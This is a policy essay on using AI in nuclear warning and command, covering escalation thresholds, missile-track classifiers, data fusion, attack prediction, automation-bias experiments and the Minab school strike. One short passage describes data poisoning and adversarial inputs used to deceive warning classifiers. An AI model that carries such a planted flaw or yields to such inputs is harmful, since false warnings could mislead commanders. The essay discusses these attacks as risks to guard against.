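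A defender of Boyd could reply that enough confusion would paralyse the other side before it fired. The paralysis would have to be almost complete, because a single submarine crew with valid orders could still destroy many cities, and any commanders with pre-delegated authority could fire without their leaders. Once a nuclear war had begun, ending it would require someone on the other side who could understand an offer, accept it and make the forces obey. Boyd himself wanted a grand strategy that ended conflicts on favourable terms without leading to another.

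Boyd also did not present the loop as a nuclear strategy. His slides divide conflict into attrition, manoeuvre and moral conflict, and place "present-day nuclear planners" under attrition, alongside the armies of the First World War. Attrition relies on destructive force and measures success by targets destroyed. Getting inside the enemy's loop belongs mainly to the other two kinds of conflict.

The fast armies Boyd admired also let junior commanders act on their own initiative within an agreed aim. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western forces, with their tradition of decentralised command, may be especially well placed to benefit from AI. Nuclear forces deliberately give up the speed that comes from junior commanders' initiative through launch codes and the two-person rule.

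### Can AI do the orienting?

Boyd's emphasis on orientation suggests that AI could instead help a leader understand what the other side is doing and why. Several writers doubt that current systems can do this safely.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a tool that only assists can come to do the orienting. The system filters and ranks information before a person sees it, and people question it less because it is quick and consistent. Reports on the results of a commander's actions come back through the same data systems, so the commander may judge success by whether the system's picture is consistent instead of by what happened on the ground. The loop becomes self-referential and repeats its own errors. Boyd gave a similar warning about command systems that make people look inward, which he expected to fall apart because they lost touch with their surroundings. The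 command posts' matching displays in the false alarm of November 1979 were a small example of this problem.

Orlando argues that AI copes badly with new situations because it doesn't understand cause and effect. According to RTVI, his evidence includes the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, and GPT-4's inability to explain its own reasoning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its limitations are weak evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

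A better reason for doubt is that, however capable the models are, it is hard to test whether a system reads an opponent correctly. Testers need cases in which they know the right answer, and there has never been a confirmed nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. They can use exercises and past crises, but would not know how well the results carried over to a future crisis. Human advisers also lack this experience, though a leader can at least question several with different backgrounds.

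How these tools affect their users is also uncertain. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) discuss US Army experiments with generative AI in planning and command exercises, and say the technology's true impact on human thinking and decisions is unexplored.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Boyd's theory describes how one side in a contest tries to outpace the other. Thomas Schelling, an economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the 1950s, examined what happens when both sides know that striking first would help. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could be driven toward war by their own reasoning. Each fears an attack, then fears what the other's fear might lead it to do, and so on, until a small initial probability of war grows into a large one.

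A simple example, using illustrative losses that are not Schelling's, shows how speed matters. A government loses 100 if its rival strikes first, 50 if it strikes first itself, 80 if both strike at about the same time, and nothing if both wait. Peace is therefore best for both, but a government that expects an attack would rather strike, because it would then lose 80 instead of 100.

Let *q* be the probability, in the government's view, that its rival will strike. Waiting has an expected loss of 100*q*. Striking has an expected loss of 80*q* + 50(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 50/70, or about 71 per cent, and above that the government prefers to strike. More generally:

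**threshold = loss from striking first / (loss from striking first + loss from being struck first − loss if both strike)**

A lower threshold is more dangerous because it takes less fear to make a strike look worthwhile. The table shows how the threshold changes when either side becomes faster in one of two ways.

| What speed changes | Loss if struck first | Loss if striking first | Loss if both strike | Threshold |
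|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50 | 80 | 71% |
| The government's own first strike is more effective | 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| The rival's first strike is more effective | 130 | 50 | 80 | 50% |
| Both first strikes are more effective | 130 | 20 | 80 | 29% |
| The government's own retaliation is more secure | 85 | 50 | 80 | 91% |
| The rival's retaliation is more secure | 100 | 70 | 80 | 78% |

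If speed lets a government destroy more of its rival's weapons in a first strike, its loss from striking first falls from 50 to 20, and its threshold drops to 50 per cent. The rival's threshold also falls to 50 per cent, even though it has gained nothing, because being struck first has become worse. If both acquire this kind of speed, both thresholds fall to 29 per cent.

Speed that only protects a government's ability to retaliate has the opposite effect. The government might use it to disperse its forces or restore damaged command links sooner. If being struck first then means a loss of 85 instead of 100, waiting is less dangerous and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. The rival's threshold also rises, because it would lose more by attacking a government that can reliably hit back.

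Suspicion alone can cause a strike, even if neither government has planned an attack or acquired a faster weapon. Suppose governments A and B each see a 30 per cent chance that the other is planning an unprovoked attack. Each would strike first only if it put the chance of being attacked above a threshold of 71 per cent, so both wait. A then comes to think it 60 per cent likely that B believes both sides have the more effective first strike. If B does believe this, its threshold is 29 per cent, and its 30 per cent estimate is enough to make it strike. A must therefore add the chance that B attacks out of fear, which is 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or 42 per cent. This raises A's estimate from 30 to 72 per cent, just above its own threshold, so A now prefers to strike.

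When striking first brings an advantage, a government that stops to check whether its fear is well founded gives a frightened rival time to strike. This pressure to act quickly makes the kind of checking that exposed past false alarms hardest to justify when a mistake would do the most harm.

Real leaders do not calculate this way, and different losses would give different thresholds. For the United States and Russia, the losses from striking first would be much closer to the losses from being struck first, because each could expect devastating retaliation from the other's surviving forces. Their thresholds should therefore be well above those in the example, and gaining a few minutes would change them little. The effect could be larger between states with small arsenals, or if AI made it much easier to find mobile launchers or submarines.

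The claim that AI gives a government "decision advantage" can refer to different kinds of speed. Software that reroutes messages around destroyed command posts mainly protects the ability to retaliate. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images within minutes can make a first strike more effective, even if its owner wants it for warning. A rival that learns of the project cannot easily tell its purpose and may plan on the assumption that it is meant for a first strike.

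Each government in the example is safer when the other's threshold is high, so each has a reason to make its rival feel less vulnerable. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, argued that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack is compatible with a strong military policy and can even improve one's own position. A government that followed this advice would use AI to make its own weapons and command links harder to destroy, and would let its rival know. It would be much more cautious about tools for finding the rival's hidden forces, because success could give the rival a reason to fire first.

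## What AI would do between the sensors and the leader

Officials and writers use "AI" for at least three kinds of software that could work between a missile warning and a president, and each tends to fail differently. Rule-based automation follows instructions written in advance, such as raising an alert when the heat from a launch passes a set level. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can trace the reason, but the rules may not cover something nobody foresaw, such as the Moon rising in front of a radar. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories, such as missiles and harmless objects. It can pick up patterns too subtle to write down as rules, but it is unreliable on cases unlike its examples. A language model produces text using patterns learned from existing writing. It can summarise a report or draft an option, but it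 can state falsehoods just as fluently.

Much of the AI already in nuclear command is rule-based. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile-warning systems use rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to people to check. They add that security planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also reports that "simpler forms" of AI already work in early-warning sensors. The claim that the United States uses AI in nuclear command can therefore be true even if no language models are used there.

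Even a single work can use these terms inconsistently. Mishra and Reiner describe expert systems, which apply stored specialist knowledge to a problem, as programs that improve with experience. They also call these systems deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same answer. But a program that keeps learning may answer the same question differently next month. A military command that wanted determinism would have to stop the program from learning while in use and test every new version before using it.

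The table lists six jobs for software, roughly in the order of the warning chain. "In use" means at least one published account describes the software as working.

| Job | In use | In development or proposed | A typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting missile tracks | Alerts at preset thresholds | Classifiers that recognise missiles | Misjudging an unfamiliar object |
| Combining data | Attack-assessment algorithms, NORAD's Pathfinder | A single constantly updated picture of threats | One fault reaches every display |
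| Predicting an attack | Commercial forecasting, with no documented role in nuclear command | Continuous watch over launchers and messages | Many false alarms for each real attack |
| Summarising the situation | Automatic reports on the readiness of a country's own forces | Summaries by language models | Invented facts or lost caveats |
| Drafting options | Display of options and their consequences | New options written during a crisis | A misread request or a hidden assumption |
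| Routing messages | Automatic composition of launch orders | Choice of the best path through a damaged network | Trusting a link that an enemy controls |

### Sorting missile tracks from false ones

Warning software links successive detections of an object into a track, an estimate of where the object came from and where it is going. In 2024 Northrop Grumman, a defence contractor, was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. According to Agahi, the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile.

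A classifier of this kind typically gives each track a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a track counts as a missile. Raising the cut-off removes more false tracks but also rejects more real missiles. A promise to reduce false tracks is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of real missiles the software misses at the same cut-off. Agahi does not say how much the software reduces false tracks, what share of real missiles it misses, or whether the Space Force has put it into service.

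She also describes a proposal to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Test launches supply real examples, so this idea is easier to check than most of the others. But a signature can show only what someone launched, because a missile looks the same in a test and in an attack. The four missiles that the Soviet Union fired from the Kuril Islands in March 1980 were part of an exercise, and a perfect match would have confirmed only that they were real missiles. A missile that has never flown would have no signature on file.

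An enemy could also try to deceive the classifier. The Federation of American Scientists warns of data poisoning, which is tampering with training data so that the model learns a hidden flaw, and of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a working model misread them. Rule-based software can be tampered with too, but engineers can inspect its rules line by line, whereas such a flaw in a large model can go unnoticed because the model is opaque.

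### Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data

The US warning and attack assessment system already combines its feeds automatically. Saltini and colleagues write that when sensors report a launch, the software immediately calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to target. Analytical tools then compare the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alarm is genuine.

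Pathfinder, a newer NORAD tool, merges military, commercial and government data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. The data used to sit in separate systems, so nobody at NORAD could see all of it together. Mishra and Reiner, citing a 2021 news report, say operators can now assess threats faster. They give no figures for how much faster, or for how often the merged picture is wrong.

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, requested proposals for a more ambitious system. The request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, calls for software that would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of threats in space and from missiles. According to the request, existing tools have trouble telling apart objects that fly close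 together, a familiar problem in missile defence, where a warhead may travel among decoys and debris.

New data would have to appear on the display within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. The normal flow would be 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Companies can stand out by showing that their software stays under two seconds during such a burst. This is a sensible test, because a large attack would flood the system with data just when officers most needed it to work. The limit covers only the software, though, and officers would still have to understand what it displays.

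Each alert would come with a confidence score. To be useful, the score must be calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 alerts marked "90 per cent" turn out to be real. Testers can check this for rocket launches, which are common, but not for nuclear attacks. The Defense Innovation Unit favours companies that can test their models on representative cases and generate synthetic data, so a score for nuclear attacks would be calibrated against a simulation. The unit's request also requires transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which an officer could use to see whether two apparently independent confirmations came from the same sensor.

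The request is for alerts that could support an analyst making the judgement, a person supervising the software, or an automated process. It also covers a direct feed to other machines that would "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". It does not mention nuclear command. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) places the project in missile defence, where crews must decide quickly which targets to fire their scarce interceptors at. The project's output could still reach nuclear commanders, because many American warning and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Proposals were not due until 24 September, so the project is at most a prototype in development.

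### Predicting an attack before launch

Chambers and colleagues thought that watching an enemy's preparations could give leaders far more time than better sensors could. AI might do more of this watching than human analysts can. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst spots them, according to GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*.

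In the system Mishra and Reiner describe, image-recognition software would search satellite pictures for mobile launchers and submarines, while language software would scan diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for a change in tone or alert status. A statistical model would then combine these signs with past patterns to estimate the probability of an attack. Mishra and Reiner say that language tools "often are" applied to communications in nuclear command, but they name no example.

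The best-documented commercial example is Rhombus Power, an American company with a $200 million Air Force contract for a platform to support strategic decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the company's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security apparatus did.

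That is a success rate of 78 per cent, which the magazine suggests might be too low for starting a nuclear war. The bigger problem is that the rate means little without knowing what the software predicted. A program that predicted each day that nobody would use a nuclear weapon would have been right every day since the bombing of Nagasaki, but useless as a warning.

Suppose that in any given week there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a rival is preparing a nuclear strike, and that a tool is right 78 per cent of the time whether or not the rival is preparing one. Over 10,000 such weeks, the tool would raise about 2,200 false alarms and would probably detect the one real case. An alarm would therefore raise the chance of a coming strike from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,800. That might justify asking analysts to look more closely, but little else.

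The danger of these errors depends on whether officials respond to a predicted attack by planning for it or by trying to prevent it. The concern in The New Republic is preventive action, which means stopping missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes on the launchers. The American military calls this "left of launch" because the period before a launch lies to the left on a timeline. If the prediction is false, preventive action could start a war that would not otherwise have happened.

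Even an accurate tool could frighten the other side into firing early. The magazine quotes Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, as warning that widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces would be especially destabilising.

The same surveillance could also calm a crisis by showing that a feared attack is not being prepared. Rhombus officials told Politico that they had helped calm a confrontation between Pakistan and India. By their account, the company spotted movements at Pakistani bases that India might have misread as preparations for a nuclear strike. The magazine's account includes no independent confirmation of this claim.

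### Summarising the situation for a conference

The people on a warning call need to know what the sensors have detected, how certain the analysts are and what condition their own forces are in. According to Saltini and colleagues, rule-based software already tracks the readiness of nuclear forces continuously, so nobody has to telephone each unit. In November 2024, General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said AI could help him more quickly understand the status of his forces and the products of intelligence and surveillance.

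A language model could go further by condensing dozens of reports into a few sentences. The safest design would make it retrieve passages from an approved set of documents and link each sentence to its source. Mishra and Reiner say that such retrieval reduces hallucinations, which are statements the model invents. The model could still leave out a report or turn "a possible launch" into "a launch". Mishra and Reiner name no language model that summarizes reports this way in nuclear command.

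Chatbots are already in wide use elsewhere in the Pentagon. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that about three million people are on the department's AI platform. It also attributes to the department a near miss in the spring of 2026, when American forces almost boarded a Chinese ship after an intelligence report written with the help of AI wrongly flagged it as carrying components for nuclear weapons.

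Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot to help write the report. Few details are public, and the case did not involve missile warning, but it shows how a false statement in a routine document can nearly lead to a military operation before someone catches it. People listening to a warning call would have minutes to catch such an error.

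Human summaries fail too. William Odom's first two calls to Brzezinski reported missiles that did not exist. A model that showed the sensor data beside its summary might have exposed the error sooner, but one given only the faulty display would have repeated it.

### Drafting and comparing options

Saltini and colleagues write that software at Strategic Command and NORAD already presents leaders with options and their consequences. They cite a page from the Pentagon's Physical Security Enterprise and Analysis Group, whose name suggests that it deals with guarding sites. The software may well exist, but this page is weak public evidence of what it does.

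In a November 2024 talk quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Cotton said he would like AI to help him respond faster when a president tells him what he wants done, so that he could promise options in "a couple of minutes" rather than "a couple of hours". He added that his headquarters did not have, and never would have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

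The example assumes that the president asks for an option outside the prepared plans, and that the crisis is slow enough for a wait of hours to be acceptable. In Blair's timetable for a massive attack, a two-minute wait for new options would use more than a quarter of the president's seven minutes. Cotton's proposal therefore fits a regional war much better than a strike on the silos.

To write a new option, planners must choose targets, match weapons to them, work out flight paths and timing, and estimate how many people would die. Most of this is calculation, which ordinary planning programs can do in a way that engineers can check. A language model would be more useful for turning the president's request into instructions for those programs and then describing the results in plain words.

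An error in interpreting an instruction or summarizing the options could be serious and hard to notice. The instruction "Hit their missile forces, but keep casualties low" doesn't specify how low, so a model would have to choose a limit or ask for one. The estimate of deaths depends on assumptions about wind, fallout and how many people are indoors, which a short summary might omit. Any ranking of the options also depends on the priorities someone set in the software.

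Saltini and colleagues say AI could eventually generate, evaluate and reorder strike options continuously as new intelligence arrives. They base this on the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 American nuclear review. Their reading is plausible, but the phrase doesn't show that such a system exists. Options that keep changing would also be harder for a president to compare, because their ranking might change during the briefing.

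Commanders in conventional wars already say AI has made their work much faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said that AI tools, which he did not name, had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*. Agahi cites the American strike that hit a school in Minab as a warning about flawed assessments in that war, but Arab News notes that the United States has not disclosed whether AI was involved, so the strike is weak evidence about AI. Cooper's figures are also weak evidence about nuclear planning, where there are fewer choices and each matters far more.

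### Routing messages over damaged networks

Software already composes the launch order once the president has decided. At a 2025 panel of Air Force and Space Force officers, Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said that AI should choose how messages travel, finding the fastest and most secure path from the decision-maker to the forces. He said signals would be going "in 100 different directions", some of them compromised, and a human operator could not tell which path was safest. Neuman said he "would envision" this use of AI, so he was describing an aim rather than a working system.

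A routing program treats the network as a set of links, each with a delay and a chance of working. Suppose one path has two links that each work 90 per cent of the time, and another has four links that each work 97 per cent of the time. If the links fail independently, the short path delivers the message 81 per cent of the time and the long one about 89 per cent, so a program looking for reliability would choose the long one. But the sender could also use both. With *a* and *b* as the chances that each path works:

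**chance that at least one copy arrives = 1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)**

In this example the result is about 98 per cent, better than either path alone. American procedure already applies this principle by sending the launch order over several channels at once. Clever routing would therefore help less with a short launch order than with traffic that cannot be sent over every channel, such as a conference call with the president or reports from bases after an attack.

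The main danger is that an enemy could take control of a link and make it look healthy to attract traffic. A program trained on peacetime data would also have had no examples of a network under nuclear attack to learn from. The codes in a launch order limit the harm because they let a crew reject a forged message whatever path it took, but they don't help if the real message never arrives.

Neuman insisted on a human in the loop because nobody could trust the output if the input data were corrupt. By his own account, though, the operator could verify that a message was complete and genuine but would have to trust the software's choice of route.

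Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict from past data when equipment will fail, so that maintenance can be planned around it. This is probably the least risky proposal. A wrong prediction might lead to an unnecessary repair or an unexpected breakdown, and technicians would have time to notice. Like better routing, it mainly helps a country's orders get through after an attack, which makes waiting safer without threatening anyone else's weapons.

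### Stated aims and documented systems

American officials have become much more open about wanting AI in nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner point out that the 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI directly, only new technology for displaying information and analysing data. In October 2024 Cotton said that his command was developing "human-led decision support tools" that used AI. In March 2025 he went further and promised Congress that he would use AI to speed up human decisions.

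Mishra and Reiner take this as a sign that integration is "gaining momentum". The rest of Cotton's statement is more modest. He says that the command needs data scientists and that opportunities exist to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most of the work is still ahead. He had also called for research into the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could bring into nuclear decisions.

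Correll gave a similar picture in August 2026. He wanted AI to help spot patterns that leaders had missed, and he wanted data from space sensors and intelligence agencies combined. But he said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use. According to GovCIO, programmes often fail to mature, and intelligence data stays inside separate agencies and commands.

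Correll also sees AI as a cause of the time pressure. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that he warned AI could help adversaries improve cyberattacks or find targets faster, leaving less time for decisions and making escalation more likely.

Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that cutting-edge AI is already being integrated. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI has given the American nuclear weapons laboratories access to its reasoning models, and that Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate how its Claude model performs on nuclear matters and what risks it poses. But these laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning system. Evaluating what a chatbot knows about nuclear weapons is also very different from using it to brief a president. They acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they have "connected the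 dots" from public sources. The secrecy is equally consistent with working systems and with very little having been built.

### The Pentagon's question to Anthropic

In February 2026, two news reports described a quarrel over using AI to stop an incoming missile. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons, and Michael wanted to know whether that rule would apply if Claude could help stop the missiles.

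The reports differ on the date of the exchange and the missiles involved. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December and describes hypersonic missiles. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* places the meeting "last month", which would mean January, and describes a single intercontinental missile.

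The two sides disagree about the answer. Officials say Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out, and that this outraged Michael. An Anthropic spokesman called that account "patently false" and said all the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. No recording or transcript has settled the matter, and both sides gave their versions during a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic refused to permit autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump later ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology.

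Michael asked about shooting a missile down. He did not ask, in either report, whether Claude could assess an attack for the president or recommend a response. Firing an interceptor at a false target wastes a scarce weapon, but retaliating against a false attack starts a nuclear war. The Philadelphia Inquirer blurs this difference when it says that speed could be critical to "detection and counterstrike".

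## Would faster assessment give leaders more time?

Supporters of AI in nuclear warning argue that it could give a president more time to think. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, makes this argument in ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*. If software detected an attack and combined the data faster, he says, the president might have more time and better information to decide whether to fire at once, ride out the attack or do something else. He thinks even a few minutes would matter, and that an advanced model might be faster and more accurate than people.

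The argument rests on five premises:

1. Assessing an attack uses up time that the leader could otherwise have.
2. AI can shorten the assessment without making it less accurate.
3. The minutes saved reach the leader.
4. The leader uses them to deliberate.
5. Rivals do not respond in ways that shorten everyone's time again.

If AI makes the assessment less accurate, the leader has more time to decide but lacks the information needed to use that time well. If any other premise fails, the leader either gains no extra time or benefits little from it.

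### Is assessment the bottleneck?

In Blair's timetable for a massive Russian attack, the first assessment takes three minutes, so AI could save at most three minutes at that stage. But a massive attack is relatively easy to recognise. Analysts could take much longer to interpret a few missiles launched during a conventional war, along with cyberattacks on the warning network. Agahi expects that analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing volume of satellite, radar and intelligence data in a crisis. Vaddi's best example is keeping track of destroyed targets once a nuclear war has begun. Planners need to know which targets other weapons have already destroyed, and he doubts that people could keep up while the president makes decisions by the minute or the hour.

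Even so, other steps take at least as long as the assessment, and leaders can gain time without AI. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together 30 people from government, universities and research groups to discuss AI in nuclear command. The workshop's report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), says that other ways of creating decision time may carry more or less risk than AI. Participants knew of no official American guidance for comparing the options. The comparison should include the rehearsals, better connections for advisers and extra submarines at sea that Chambers and colleagues considered.

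A government could adopt both AI and these other measures. But according to discussion at the workshop, much of the American system is too old to run AI immediately, so an annual exercise for senior advisers could help years sooner than AI.

### Accuracy without real attacks

Some of the best evidence that AI can speed up military analysis comes from the Maven Smart System, an American targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that an Army unit with twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

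Maven's own accuracy is less impressive. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing the Pentagon's data, says Maven identifies roughly 60 per cent of objects correctly. Both figures can be right, because only the first includes the work of a team that could correct the software, and together they suggest that much of the accuracy comes from people checking the results.

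Soldiers can often inspect a conventional target after a strike and find out whether the software was right. A nuclear warning tool would get no such feedback about attacks, since no nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state has ever been confirmed. Higgins warns that a model trained without real data from a nuclear conflict could fail in an actual one.

The lack of data affects false alarms and missed attacks differently. Testers can measure false alarms on real data, because every day without an attack is a test, but even this takes a long time. If a tool runs for *n* years without a false alarm, and false alarms occur independently at a steady rate, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* a year. Ten years without a false alarm would therefore still be compatible with a true rate of one every three and a third years. Testers would have to start counting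 again after a major software update.

Testers can measure missed attacks only in simulations. By the same rule, 300 simulated attacks without a miss would put the miss rate below 1 per cent, but only for attacks that resemble the simulations. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would help with mistakes that come from one set of data, but not with mistakes that come from an assumption about the enemy shared by all the simulations.

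Human analysts have never seen a real nuclear attack either, and a new tool only has to improve on them. But decades of false alarms have given analysts a record of handling misleading signals, which a new model would lack at first. Analysts can also explain their doubts to a colleague.

An enemy could also feed the software false information. Shanahan warns of deepfakes (fabricated audio or video) of leaders making statements during a crisis. He also fears that language models could produce disinformation to distort the indicators officials watch for signs of an attack. A nuclear-armed rival has little reason to fake its own attack, since that might provoke real retaliation, but it has good reason to hide its preparations. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might fake an attack by either of them.

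This danger is greatest for tools that analyze messages, news and video. To fake a missile launch in the sensor data, someone would have to fool both infrared satellites and radar, or tamper with the computers that combine their data. Someone forging a speech has to fool only one program, and faster analysis leaves people less time to check whether the speech is genuine.

### The minutes people need to check the software

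Someone has to check an AI assessment before anyone relies on it, and the check also takes time:

**minutes gained = minutes the software saves − minutes people spend checking it**

If software did the three-minute assessment in ten seconds and officers checked it for two minutes, the president would gain 50 seconds. If they skipped the check, the president would gain almost three minutes but would receive any mistakes the software made. Supporters of faster assessment therefore cannot count the same minutes as both time for checking and extra time for the president.

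The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded the workshop, and its head, Anthony Aguirre, wrote a background paper for it. He thinks there would probably not be enough time to check an AI system's conclusions independently when missiles can arrive within minutes.

Officers could check the AI assessment against the original sensor data while staff are contacting the president and the advisers, so the check wouldn't delay the briefing. In Blair's timetable, reaching them takes about five minutes after the first confidence report. This would work only if the officers could get the data quickly and had the authority to stop the call.

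### Experiments on automation bias

Even with time to check a machine's output, officers might not check it properly. Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Military crews have both relied too heavily on automated systems and wrongly distrusted them. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units' practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

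*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

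People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some of these changes were corrections, so a lower figure is not always better. But the pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people more likely to rely on it.

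People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. Difficulty therefore seems to have made people rely more on advice, whether it came from an AI or a human. The harder rounds both shortened the time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the shorter time.

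In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
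|---|---|---|
| Decisions with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer that the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate of that error when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all decisions, less than half the civilians' rate of 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the danger of a faulty tool because they include decisions where the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated error rates were about twice as high.

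Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, but their totals cast doubt on this. Each person had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four of every nine rounds, so the 702 civilians should have received it about 1,560 times. That is close to the 1,592 decisions in the table, which suggests that the total includes cases where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People who were right from the start and kept their answer would then apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment is much better evidence of how often people follow bad advice than of how often they reject good advice.

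It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They had more experience with AI and had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The cadets still did better after a statistical adjustment for these differences. But the civilians had taken part three years earlier, and the analysis cannot separate the effect of the timing from the effect of being a cadet. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the cause.

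A warning centre differs from the experiment in another way. The advice about aircraft was wrong about half the time, while a tool that the military put into service would presumably be right nearly always. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A better tool could still be worth having:

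**share of errors that get through = share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that people accept**

For illustration, if a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people accept a fifth of its mistakes, 2 per cent of its outputs are errors that get through. If a better tool is wrong 1 per cent of the time but people accept nine-tenths of its mistakes, 0.9 per cent are. The better tool does less harm overall, but its users would catch only one mistake in ten, which is a serious weakness if a single mistake could start a nuclear war.

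Aguirre says that people rarely decide the machines are wrong, and find it hard to do so. The false alarm of June 1980 is more encouraging, because officers with separate sensor data rejected what their displays showed. Automation bias may therefore depend as much on what other information officers have as on their attitude to machines.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, an American missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, presents the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

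Early reports mostly blamed people. In March, Military Times reported that former military officials had pointed to outdated information that people had supplied to Maven. Bloomberg later obtained accounts of an internal Pentagon inquiry from officials, and these gave AI a larger role. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises them. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the intelligence database used for targeting still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database.

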